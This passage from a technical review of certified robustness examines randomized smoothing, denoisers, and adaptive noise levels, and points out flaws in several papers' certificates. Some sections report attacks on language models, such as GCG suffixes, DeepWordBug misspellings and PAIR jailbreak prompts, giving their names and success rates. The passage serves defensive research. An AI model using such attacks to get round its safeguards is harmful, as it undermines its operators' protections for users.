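Even if all copies of a prompt get the same answer, the defense can certify r changed tokens only if ρ exceeds one half. When a fraction f of the tokens is visible, ρ is at most (1 − f)^r. With 10% visible, the defense can certify at most six changed tokens, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. With 20% visible, the limit is three, since 0.8³ is 0.51 and 0.8⁴ is 0.41. With 30% visible, the limit is one, since 0.7² is 0.49. With half visible, the defense can't certify even one changed token, because ρ is at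 most 0.5.

The printed condition has limits too, because 100,000 unanimous copies at an error rate of 0.001 prove a lead of only 99.986 points. It therefore requires ρ to be above 0.000069. The last two columns below follow from this arithmetic and don't appear in the paper:

| Tokens visible | Median reported by Cheng and colleagues | Limit under the printed condition | Limit under the proof's condition |
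|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 |
| 20% | 24 | 42 | 3 |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 |
| 40% | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | none |
| 60% | 12 | 10 | none |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | none |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | none |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | none |

All the reported medians are higher than the proof allows. The medians for 50%, 60% and 70% are also higher than the faulty condition allows, so the algebra can't be the only problem. The paper also reports an average certificate of 14.6 tokens at a retained fraction of 0.7, which is twice the largest value its own algorithm could return for any prompt.

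Cheng and colleagues recommend showing 70% of the tokens, but at that level the defense certifies nothing. Certifying against one changed token requires showing only about 40%, which gives an MMLU score of 62.4%, 6 points lower than with 90% shown. At least 90% of the copies must also agree. Certifying against three changed tokens requires showing 20% and about 99% agreement, and the score falls to 48.6%. For six changed tokens, the defense must show 10% and needs about 97% agreement, and the score is 34.2%.

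The proof compares prompts of equal length, so it covers replaced tokens but not added ones. But the threat the paper describes includes insertions, and GCG, one of the attacks it tests, appends tokens. Lower success rates for GCG may still be real, but the certificate doesn't guarantee them.

The comparison with SmoothLLM is doubtful for a similar reason. Cheng and colleagues give its certified accuracy as 62.1% in a table but 4.2% in the text, which they seem to have copied from the wrong column. They also don't explain how they certified it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a 2023 defense using random character changes, apparently SmoothLLM, provides no certificates for individual inputs.

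### An experiment that would separate the effects

Other recent work combines noisy training and smoothing, which makes their effects hard to separate. Huang and colleagues' *AdaptDel*, which varies the deletion rate with input length, fine-tunes RoBERTa in the same way for every smoothed version and compares the results with an unsmoothed RoBERTa. This comparison measures the loss that remains after training, but not how much the training removed. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defends against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a pretrained model. It adds noise to both the fine-tuning data and the test inputs and treats the two as one defense. The paper's rationale is that noise makes sharply curved class boundaries less common. If so, the training could also change a model's answers on clean inputs, which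 is another reason to test it separately.

A better experiment would compare three versions of one model. The first has no extra tuning. The second trains on ordinary, unmasked examples, and the third on masked copies of those same examples for the same number of steps. All three then answer the same harmless questions, once in full and once through the same set of saved masks. The results might look like this, with invented figures in percent:

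| Tuning | Full questions | Vote over copies with 40% visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 45 |
| Unmasked examples | 67 | 46 |
| Masked examples | 66 | 60 |

In this case, training on masks would have recovered 14 points that ordinary tuning on the same examples did not, but it would have lowered the score on full questions by one point. The total loss would be 8 points, from 68% for the original model to 60% for the defended one. The second version is needed because one might otherwise credit the masks with 15 points, and the third version's score on full questions is needed to show the damage to ordinary use.

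The six-point gap between 66% and 60% would include the effect of missing information, and perhaps also errors that longer or better training could remove, as on RT-IoT2022. Giving the masked copies to a much stronger model could help separate the two. If the stronger model's vote is correct on a question the tuned model got wrong, the copies probably still contained enough information, unless the stronger model could answer without reading the question. Testing it on the answer options alone, with the question blanked out, would show how often that happens.

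Several details would decide whether the results are useful:

- The retained fractions should include values below one half, which allow a certificate.
- The training examples should include ordinary tasks and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, not just safety labels.

- The experimenters should repeat the training with different random seeds, since a single run can't distinguish a real difference of a few points from luck.
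- With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points. To measure a loss of one or two points, they would need closer to 10,000.

The experiment doesn't need certificates, so a few hundred masked copies per question would be enough, instead of the 100,000 that Cheng and colleagues used. Training would take more compute than running the copies, because it involves three versions of the model instead of one and several runs of each tuned version.

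## Trials of removing the noise before classifying

Unlike fine-tuning on noisy inputs, denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged. It adds a denoiser, a second model that tries to reconstruct the clean input from each noised copy. The system then classifies the reconstructions and takes the usual vote.

The certificate still holds when a denoiser is added, because the proof allows any base classifier, and the denoiser and classifier together form one. A bad denoiser lowers p_A and shrinks the certified radius, but it can't make the certificate false. The only condition is that the denoiser works from the noised copy alone. If it also used the original input, an attacker's change could affect the label in a way the proof doesn't cover.

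For the same reason, a denoiser can't bring back information the noise has destroyed. It adds general knowledge of what clean inputs look like, which a good enough classifier could learn to apply directly to noised copies. So any accuracy a denoiser recovers was lost because the classifier handled noise badly.

### Denoisers built for one classifier

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *Denoised Smoothing*. They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, in two ways. The first minimises the squared difference between the denoised image and the clean one. The second rewards the denoiser when the fixed classifier gives both images the same label. The second way requires access to the classifier's internals, so for classifiers available only as an online service, they trained the denoiser with other classifiers as stand-ins.

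Denoisers trained the second way left strange artefacts in the images but produced higher certified accuracy. They had apparently learned to make noised images recognisable to the classifier, not necessarily to restore them.

These are the results for a ready-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, in percent:

| System | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 12 | 4 |
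| Denoiser trained with stand-in classifiers | 56 | 31 |
| Denoiser trained with this classifier | 60 | 33 |
| No denoiser, network trained on noise | 70 | 52 |

Without the defense, the pretrained network gets about 76% right, and smoothing it without retraining or denoising loses 64 points. The better denoiser recovered 48 of those points, while retraining the classifier on noisy inputs recovered 58. At this noise level, then, nearly all of the loss occurred because the network had not been trained on noisy inputs.

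### One step of a diffusion model

Image generation research soon produced better denoisers. A diffusion model learns to predict the clean image from a noised one at many noise levels, and generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used publicly available diffusion models as denoisers for publicly available classifiers, without training either.

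They only had to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to the image, while a diffusion model expects an image that is also scaled down. At step t, its input is

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. Multiplying a smoothed copy by √α_t gives the same mixture if

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

The program therefore looks up the step at which this holds, rescales the copy and runs the denoiser. These diffusion models use colour values from −1 to 1, which doubles σ, so a noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1.0. That makes α_t 0.5, and the program multiplies every value by about 0.71.

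A diffusion model normally continues from there through all the remaining steps. At each step, it estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with the current noisy image, and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate because certification already needs thousands of copies per image, and the full process would multiply the computation by hundreds. They also stop there because the first estimate is computed from the entire noised copy, so adding fresh noise can only destroy information.

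The single estimate is blurry because, as *DiffSmooth* (2023) shows, it approximates the mean of the images that the full process could generate, and averaging blurs whatever those images don't share. The full process returns sharper pictures, but their details are often invented, and classifiers recognised these pictures less often than the blurry estimates. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also describes errors that build up over the steps, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found on ImageNet that the variance from extra steps systematically lowered clean accuracy.

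The fresh noise causes the harm, though, not the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a sampler that takes 18 steps without adding noise. On single copies of CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0, it raised the accuracy of a Wide ResNet from 35.8% to 53.8% and that of a vision transformer from 50.8% to 54.0%. It requires 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy, so certifying with it takes a lot of compute.

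With the single step, clean accuracy after the vote was as follows, in percent, with the loss in points in brackets:

| Data and classifier | Undefended | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, BEiT | 88.6 | 82.8 (5.8) | 77.1 (11.5) | 60.0 (28.6) |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.9 | 88.1 (9.8) | 77.0 (20.9) | 49.5 (48.4) |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.2 | 83.8 (11.4) | 65.8 (29.4) | 33.2 (62.0) |

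BEiT is a large vision transformer with 305 million parameters, and the ImageNet denoiser has 552 million. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* lists a system with models of the same sizes at 74.4% accuracy for σ = 0.5. If that system's classifier is also BEiT, the defense lowers its accuracy by about 14 points, although the result is less than two points below the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50. The per-input noise levels in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* also rely on diffusion denoisers.

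Adding the denoiser nearly triples the number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser and ViT together process 825 copies a second on one A100 graphics processor, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. If that is the time per copy, certifying one image with 10,000 copies takes about four hours. If it is per batch, certification takes about eight minutes.

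### The denoiser's share of the gain

On ImageNet, the new system's clean accuracy is 16 to 20 points higher than that of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 at the same noise levels. But its classifier, BEiT, is 12.5 points more accurate than a ResNet-50 even when neither has a defense. Compared with its own undefended classifier, the smoothed ResNet-50 loses about 9, 19 and 32 points at the three noise levels, while the new system still loses about 6, 12 and 29.

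Keeping the classifier fixed isolates the effect of the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and gave their single-step reconstructions to the same ViT. A model trained only at the noise level used in the test is an ordinary denoiser of the kind used in 2020. With such denoisers, the ViT correctly classified 79.0% of single noisy copies at σ = 0.25, 60.1% at 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0. With a denoiser trained on the full range, it correctly classified 85.5%, 72.3% and 44.8%. Training at other noise levels therefore added 6 to 12 points, even though the test never used those levels. The single-level denoisers also performed poorly at noise levels they weren't trained on. With the one trained at 0.25, accuracy at 0.5 was 16.2%.

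The diffusion denoiser and the Wide ResNet classifier both learned from CIFAR-10 alone, so their results show how well denoising works without extra data. Their clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher than that of plain noise-aware training in the runs by Sun and colleagues at σ = 0.25, but about 3 points lower at 0.5 and 18 points lower at 1.0. The networks differ, so small gaps mean little, but at high noise levels denoising was clearly less accurate than training the classifier on noisy images.

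Carlini and colleagues then fine-tuned both classifiers on denoised training images:

| Classifier | Fine-tuned on denoised images | Loss at σ = 0.25 | Loss at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | no | 11.4 | 29.4 |
| Wide ResNet | yes | 9.3 | 20.7 |
| ViT | no | 9.8 | 20.9 |
| ViT | yes | 6.7 | 16.4 |

Fine-tuning cut the Wide ResNet's accuracy loss by almost 9 points at σ = 0.5, so the reconstructions had contained useful information that the network wasn't using correctly. Replacing the Wide ResNet with the untuned ViT had the same effect. The ViT is larger, has a different design and was pretrained on far more images, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. None of them is necessary for that part of the improvement, however, because the Wide ResNet achieved it with a little extra training on the original data.

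### Plausible images of the wrong class

At high noise levels, the denoiser sometimes turns a noised photograph into a convincing picture of something else, which researchers call hallucination. The classifier then identifies what the reconstruction shows, which is the wrong answer for the original. Carlini and colleagues suspect that this is why their system does comparatively badly at large radii. On ImageNet, it certified 13.1% of images at radius 3.0, while several networks trained specially for noise certified 20% or more.

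Even a perfect diffusion model would sometimes change an image's class. Suppose that 70% of the images that could have produced a certain noised copy show cats and 30% show dogs. A classifier that labels the copy "cat" is right 70% of the time. The full diffusion process draws one of the possible images at random, so it shows a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, whatever the original was. It therefore matches the original's class only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. The sharp picture also removes the evidence of uncertainty from the classifier's input. The vote over a cat image's noised copies can still return "cat" if only a minority of them turn into dogs, but not if most of them do.

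Wrong-class reconstructions make fine-tuning harder, because a picture that now shows a dog still has the label "cat". Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, propose a method called FT-CADIS that leaves such pictures out:

1. Make several reconstructions of each training image (four for CIFAR-10, two for ImageNet).
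2. Keep those that the classifier assigns to the correct class, and train on them. If there are none, keep the one with the highest score for that class.
3. If the classifier recognises all of an image's reconstructions, also search for small changes that make them harder to classify, and train on the results.
4. Repeat the selection at every training step, since the classifier keeps changing.

Jang and colleagues expected the selection to protect accuracy. Their own comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0 shows a decline in clean accuracy (all figures except the last column are percentages):

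| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reconstructions | 54.4 | 28.1 | 0.633 |
| All reconstructions, plus hardened ones | 52.4 | 31.2 | 0.726 |
| Selected reconstructions, plus hardened ones (FT-CADIS) | 48.1 | 32.5 | 0.784 |

The selection alone lowered clean accuracy by about four points. This resembles the training method that Sun and colleagues designed to neglect hard images, which also raised the average radius. The classifier's answer is a crude test of whether a reconstruction is faithful. It removes reconstructions that show the wrong class, but also faithful ones that the classifier doesn't yet classify correctly, which are the ones it most needs in training.

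In the main CIFAR-10 results, FT-CADIS has a clean accuracy of 88.7% at σ = 0.25 and 74.9% at σ = 0.5. The same ViT reaches 91.2% and 81.5% when fine-tuned on all reconstructions, and 88.1% and 77.0% without fine-tuning. As intended, FT-CADIS has a higher certified accuracy at radius 1.0, with 39.9% against 35.5% for fine-tuning on all reconstructions.

The ImageNet results are more favourable. Clean accuracy was 81.1%, 77.0% and 66.2% at the three noise levels, nearly equal to BEiT's at the first two and six points higher at σ = 1.0. The classifier has less than a third of BEiT's parameters, and Jang and colleagues adjusted only about 1% of them, using LoRA. The classifiers differ as well as the fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection.

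### A ceiling on the lost information

These results limit how much of the loss can be due to missing information. If a system classifies 77% of images correctly from noised copies, those copies must contain enough information to do so. The best undefended accuracy minus the best smoothed accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the loss caused by missing information. With BEiT's 88.6% as the undefended accuracy, the estimate for ImageNet is about 6 points at σ = 0.25, 12 at 0.5 and 22 at 1.0. With 1,000 test images, each figure is uncertain by about three points.

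The loss of information is probably smaller, because the remainder also includes denoiser flaws, classifier errors and any shrinkage of class regions caused by the vote. At σ = 1.0, the estimate already fell from 29 points with Carlini and colleagues' system to 22 with FT-CADIS. Cohen and colleagues' network got 44% right at that noise level, so the noisy copies held enough evidence for at least another 22 points, though a ResNet-50 might not be able to use it.

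### Filling in masked words

A language model can act as its own denoiser for text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, propose SelfDenoise, which prompts the same model to fill in the masked words of each copy and then classify the completed text. Neither step needs training. When many words are missing, the model's guesses tend to change the meaning, so the system deletes the mask symbols instead. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, switch to deletion at a masking rate of 60%.

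Both papers report the same results for Alpaca, an open language model from 2023, on SST-2 and AG News. All figures are percentages, and the attack is DeepWordBug, which misspells words:

| System | Sentiment: clean | Sentiment: under attack | News topics: clean | News topics: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.0 | 52.0 | 85.0 | 58.5 |
| Masking alone | 84.0 | 52.5 | 82.0 | 58.0 |
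| SelfDenoise | 90.0 | 64.5 | 84.0 | 70.0 |

The loss falls from 5 points to none on sentiment and from 3 points to 1 on news. But every figure is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests about 200 test texts, so a loss of 5 points would be ten texts. Zhang and colleagues also chose the best settings for each method separately, and the two smoothed systems may have hidden different shares of the words. Neither system was fine-tuned on masked text. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, that fine-tuning kept the loss on news to about 2 points with 80% of the words hidden.

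The papers report that certified accuracy against changes to 5% of the words improved by 11.5% on sentiment and 26.3% on news over masking alone. These are probably relative increases, not percentage points, because the papers report improvements under attack that way, listing a rise from 57.0% to 64.5% as 13.2%.

Filling in the masked words does not invalidate the certificate. The model guesses them from the visible words alone, so if the mask hides every changed word, the original and the tampered text lead to the same completed copies. Zhang and colleagues' certificates are less reliable, though, because they come from the certification procedure of Zeng and colleagues, which assumes that an attacker's choice of words is no worse than a random one and probably overstates each certificate by one word.

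For news, filling in the hidden words also can't explain a valid certificate of this size. An average item has 43 words, and 5% of that is about two. Guaranteeing an answer against two changed words requires hiding at least 31 of the 43, or 72%, and at that rate SelfDenoise deletes the masks instead of filling them in. Any properly certified gain there must come from removing these unfamiliar symbols. For a single changed word, filling in can contribute only at masking rates between 50% and 60%.

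Ji and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, with 5% to 30% of the words masked. With 30% masked, the defended model recognised and refused 68% of the prompts from PAIR attacks aimed at the defense, compared with 66% for masking alone and 28% without a defense. Those masking rates are too low for any certificate. The figures also cover only refusals of harmful prompts, so they don't measure how well the model handles ordinary ones.

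Filling in words at least doubles the number of calls to the model, and the added calls are slower because the model must write out the whole text instead of a single label.

### Filtering copies by meaning

*CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), aims to reduce this computation and to remove copies whose meaning has changed. A language model first ranks the input's words by importance, and the system keeps only the top ones. It then makes copies by replacing a random selection of those words with synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources, groups the copies by meaning, and takes the vote only within the largest group.

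In tests with 2,000 texts from each data set, CluCERT's clean accuracy was 91.0% on sentiment and 84.3% on news, compared with 90.4% and 84.1% for SelfDenoise. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The results don't include the undefended model, so the loss of accuracy can't be calculated from them. CluCERT produces 1,000 copies about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise because it looks up synonyms instead of calling the language model for each copy. Its average certificate was also larger, at 1.58 words compared with 1.38 on sentiment and 3.51 compared with 3.08 on news.

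However, the proof doesn't support these certificates, because it assumes that hiding a changed word removes its influence. Replacing the word with a synonym keeps most of that influence, since the program has to read the word to look up its synonyms. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad", the copies that would have shown "fine" now show "poor", so a single changed word can affect every copy. SAFER also uses synonyms, but its guarantee covers only changes to listed synonyms.

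The filter can also make the certificate wrong. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 copies form one group and vote for class A, while the other 400 form a second group and vote for class B. The filter keeps only the larger group, so A appears to have 100% of the vote. If an attack can affect at most 15% of the copies, the certified minimum for A is 85%. But an attack that moves 150 copies from the first group to the second makes the second group larger, with 550 copies, and the filter then returns a unanimous vote for B.

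Shortening the input weakens the guarantee further, because the certified number of words applies to the shortened text. Changing one word in the original may alter the ranking and so change which other words remain. Wang and colleagues also prove that filtering enlarges the certificate, but they assume that filtering raises the correct class's share of the vote.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their average certificate is 1.16 words. A valid one-word certificate would mean that the model gives the same answer when someone changes "four" to "nine" in a problem. A model that can solve both versions of such a problem can't have that certificate.

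A filter leaves the certificate valid if it applies one fixed rule to each noised copy separately, without using the original text or the other copies, and if rejected copies still count in the total as votes for no class. Such a filter can remove votes from a rival class but can't raise the leading class's share.

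## Trials of varying the noise or the guarantee

Fine-tuning and denoising help a model classify inputs correctly at a given noise level. Using less noise on inputs that the model would misclassify at higher levels also reduces the accuracy loss.

Suppose an easy photograph gets a unanimous vote at every noise level up to σ = 1.0. With 100,000 noisy copies, its certified radius is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 3.8 at σ = 1.0. For a harder photograph, the correct class gets 80% of the votes at σ = 0.25 but only 35% at σ = 1.0. Its certified radius is about 0.21 at σ = 0.25, and at σ = 1.0 it is probably misclassified. A defender who must use one σ for both gives up either three quarters of the easy photograph's radius or the right answer on the harder one.

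Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) likewise want little noise near a class boundary, where more noise would move the boundary. They want more noise far from the boundary, where the limited number of copies keeps the certified radius well below the true one.

### How an attacker can change the noise level

The standard certificate assumes that the original and the tampered input receive the same σ. If a rule chooses σ based on the input, the attacker's change can also change σ. Suppose the rule picks σ = 0.25 for the hard photograph, which gives a certified radius of 0.21. A change of size 0.1 is well inside that radius, but if it makes the rule pick σ = 1.0 instead, the correct class drops to about 35% of the votes and may lose.

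Súkeník and colleagues object that earlier methods with input-dependent noise lack the formal guarantees needed to justify their certificates. One repair divides the input space into regions, each with a fixed σ, and the system creates and stores these regions as test inputs arrive. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* points out that the result for one input then depends on earlier inputs, and that the system can't process inputs in parallel.

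A proof could instead allow for a change in σ, but Súkeník and colleagues show that σ could then hardly vary, because the length of the noise varies little at any one level. On a CIFAR-10 image, this length is 27.7, give or take about 0.35, at σ = 0.5, and 24.9 at σ = 0.45. A base classifier could tell the two levels apart by how noisy a copy is, and vote for the right class at one level and against it at the other. A proof that uses only the vote share at the original input must hold for such a classifier.

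Let σ₀ be the noise level at the original input, σ₁ a lower level at the tampered one, and d the number of dimensions. No certificate is possible if

ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 ln(1 − p_A)/d.

For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, this rules out any σ₁ below 0.953σ₀. On ImageNet, the minimum is 0.994σ₀. The CIFAR-10 image has a certified radius of about 1.5 at a fixed σ of 0.5, but if σ varies, certifying even a radius of 1.0 requires every input within that distance to have a σ of at least 0.477. The real limits are tighter, because the formula only describes when the proof fails for a change of size zero. Súkeník and colleagues also designed a rule that keeps σ within the limits. They report that it eases some of the problems of a fixed σ on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but needs further improvement.

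### Certifying the choice of noise

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids these limits by requiring that σ doesn't change at all near the input. The system takes two votes:

1. It adds noise at the highest level, σ = 1.0 for CIFAR-10, and a small network votes on whether the input should get 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. The majority determines σ, and its size gives a radius within which this choice cannot change.
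2. It adds noise at the chosen level to new copies, and the classifier votes on the class. This gives the usual certified radius for that σ.
3. It returns the class with the smaller of the two radii.

Within the smaller radius, an attacker can't change the chosen σ or the class at that σ. The paper attributes its freedom to choose σ to a different proof technique, but the ordinary certificate would be enough, because the system behaves like a classifier with fixed noise wherever the chosen σ is constant. Each vote gets half the permitted error rate, which lowers the largest certifiable radius by less than 1%.

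The main comparison is with Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that uses the highest noise level at which it can certify the input. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with 10,000 copies per image. All the systems use diffusion denoisers, and the fixed-noise systems use a ready-made classifier:

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
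| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Dual, ready-made classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

The paper reports relative gains over Multiscale of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The first two amount to about 6 percentage points each. Clean accuracy is 6 points lower than Multiscale's. The gain is therefore mainly at middle radii, and some of it may come from fine-tuning the classifier instead of the denoiser.

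Fixed noise at σ = 0.5 without fine-tuning did better than even the fine-tuned dual system at radii 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25. Fine-tuning the fixed-noise classifier too would probably widen the gap in clean accuracy, since Carlini and colleagues reached 81.5% at that noise level with a fine-tuned vision transformer. But the dual system also certifies some images beyond radius 1.6, the limit for σ = 0.5 with 10,000 copies. Fixed noise at σ = 1.0 can do this too, but its clean accuracy is 20 points lower than the dual system's with the same ready-made classifier. The dual system therefore loses less clean accuracy when a few certificates at radius 2.0 are needed, but low fixed noise is better when accuracy on ordinary inputs matters most.

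Choosing σ perfectly for each image would have given a clean accuracy of at least 86.6%, because the classifier already gets that share of images right at σ = 0.25. The dual system with the ready-made classifier scored 68.3%, so wrong or undecided choices of σ lowered its accuracy by at least 18 points. A likely reason is that the network that chooses σ receives only copies noised at σ = 1.0, where the classifier itself gets just 48% of images right. Less noise at this stage would make the choice easier but limit the radius for every image.

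The training also favours large radii over clean accuracy. The target for each training image weights each noise level in proportion to the exponential of the image's certified radius at that level, estimated from 100 copies. This is meant to reflect that a wrong choice of level matters more for some images than for others. In the paper's example, one image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, so the middle level gets 71% of the weight. Another has radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so a wrong choice matters much less, and the middle level gets 36%. This weighting improved certified accuracy at almost all radii compared with training towards the best level alone. But the first image's target still gives 29% of the weight to levels that can't certify the correct answer.

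On ImageNet, with a choice between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, the fine-tuned dual system had 74.0% clean accuracy and Multiscale had 75.0%. The dual system's certified accuracy was higher than Multiscale's by 4.8 points at radius 0.5, 7.0 at 1.0 and 2.8 at 1.5, but 8.2 points lower at 2.0. Again, fixed noise at σ = 0.5 without fine-tuning did better than the dual system, with slightly higher clean accuracy (74.4%) and higher certified accuracy at every listed radius up to 1.5. The figures are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 images, so the smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance.

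The second vote adds about 60% to the computation. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for fixed noise. Multiscale averaged 20.2 seconds but needs 42.2 seconds when it has to try all three levels.

### Routing and mixing

The same proof allows a different classifier at each noise level, so the first vote can also route each input to a classifier specialized for one level. In tests with one specialist for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0, replacing both with stronger ones improved the combined system. But the combined system can't answer any input better than the specialist chosen for it.

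Routing can recover more clean accuracy if one of the models is undefended. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes a 2021 system by Mueller and colleagues in which a router with a deterministic certificate sends each input to either a standard or a robust network. An answer from the robust network is certified at radius r if, for every input within that distance, the router provably chooses the robust network and that network provably gives the same answer. An input sent to the standard network benefits from its higher accuracy but usually gets no certificate.

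Suppose a robust model gets 700 of 1,000 inputs right and certifies 450 of them. A router sends 400 of the inputs to an undefended model, which gets 360 of them right, compared with 220 for the robust model. Clean accuracy rises from 70% to 84%. If the robust model had certified 50 of those 400 inputs, certified accuracy falls from 45% to at most 40%, and it falls further if an attacker could change the routing of some of the other certified inputs.

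A system can also blend the models' class scores instead of choosing between the models, as Bai and colleagues propose in their work on adaptive smoothing. Let w be the weight of the robust model and 1 − w the weight of the undefended one, with all scores between 0 and 1. At worst, an attack makes the undefended model completely certain of a wrong class. The blended answer is still correct if the robust model's lead for the right class stays above (1 − w)/w. That threshold is 0.25 when w = 0.8. No answer can be certified this way when w is one half or less.

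If the robust model is a two-class smoothed classifier whose scores are its vote shares, a lead of 0.25 means the top class has 62.5% of the votes. Requiring that lead shrinks the certified radius from σΦ⁻¹(p_A) to σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − 0.32). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.48.

In return, the undefended model can correct narrow mistakes. If the smoothed classifier wrongly gives class B 55% and class A 45%, and the undefended model gives A a score of 0.95, the blend gives A 55% and B 45%. The undefended model can change the result only when the smoothed classifier's top class has 62.5% of the vote or less, and those inputs no longer get a certificate. The gain in clean accuracy therefore comes entirely from inputs without a guarantee. If w depends on the input, the proof has to use the lowest weight for the robust model that an attacker could cause.

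### Deletion rates that depend on length

For text, a simple rule can choose the noise from the number of words. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues delete each word of an n-word text with probability

max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

where p_min is the lowest permitted rate and k is set so that a text of average length gets about that rate. On Yelp, a set of reviews with five rating classes and an average of 134 words, they used a minimum of 90%, which makes k equal to 13. A 100-word review loses 90% of its words and a 500-word review loses 97.4%, so every review of above-average length keeps about 13 words.

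An attacker who inserts or removes words changes the deletion rate, but only slightly. Adding one word to a 500-word review raises the rate from 97.400% to 97.405%. To certify r edits, the program goes through every combination of insertions, removals and replacements and works out the new length and rate. For each one, it calculates the lowest share the leading class could have and the highest share the runner-up could have. It doesn't have to examine the altered texts themselves, because the rate depends only on length. (The printed algorithm returns the first number of edits that fails, which is one too many, but the accompanying text describes the correct rule.)

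The results on Yelp are:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended RoBERTa | 69.3 | none |
| Masking 90% of words | 57.2 | 0.61 |
| Deleting 90% of words | 58.6 | 0.75 |
| AdaptDel | 57.0 | 0.99 |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.2 | 0.77 |

The certificate for masking covers only word replacements. AdaptDel+ groups texts by length and, for each group, searches for the number of words to keep that gives the largest certificates while certified accuracy stays above a threshold (40% for Yelp).

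AdaptDel loses 12.3 points of clean accuracy compared with the undefended model, while deletion at a fixed rate loses 10.7. Across all four data sets, Huang and colleagues report that their methods were 0 to 2% less accurate on clean texts than the fixed-rate methods, with mean certificates more than 50% larger on average. AdaptDel could hardly have improved clean accuracy, because it raises the deletion rate for long texts, which can tolerate more noise, but never lowers it below the fixed rate for short ones.

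The paper claims that AdaptDel increased the number of texts covered by the median certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a single edit to an average Yelp review can produce roughly 10^7 different texts, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to about four more edits. On Yelp, the number of texts covered fell slightly, from about 10^7.2 with fixed deletion to 10^6.9 with AdaptDel.

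### A guarantee that holds on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* keeps the noise fixed and weakens the guarantee, so the system needs far fewer noised copies of each input. It replaces the certificate with a quick test. The test runs the model on one noised copy and approves the answer if the model's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs of the kind the system will receive. The defender runs the full certificate on each of them, then chooses the lowest threshold at which the quick test seldom approves an input that the full certificate rejects. To cover attacked inputs, "seldom" has to be stricter than the error rate α that the defender will tolerate. For Gaussian noise and changes up to size r, the permitted rate on the calibration set is

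Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. The calculation also adds one imaginary error for safety, so it needs at least 1,200 calibration inputs to reach 0.08%. This would explain why the paper has no result for the basic version of the method at r = 0.75.

The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will have an answer that an attacker has changed and the quick test still approves. This average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so the rate can be higher with an unlucky set. The 5% limit may not hold for an individual user or for a particular class or group of inputs. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who submit unusual inputs instead of altering ordinary ones.

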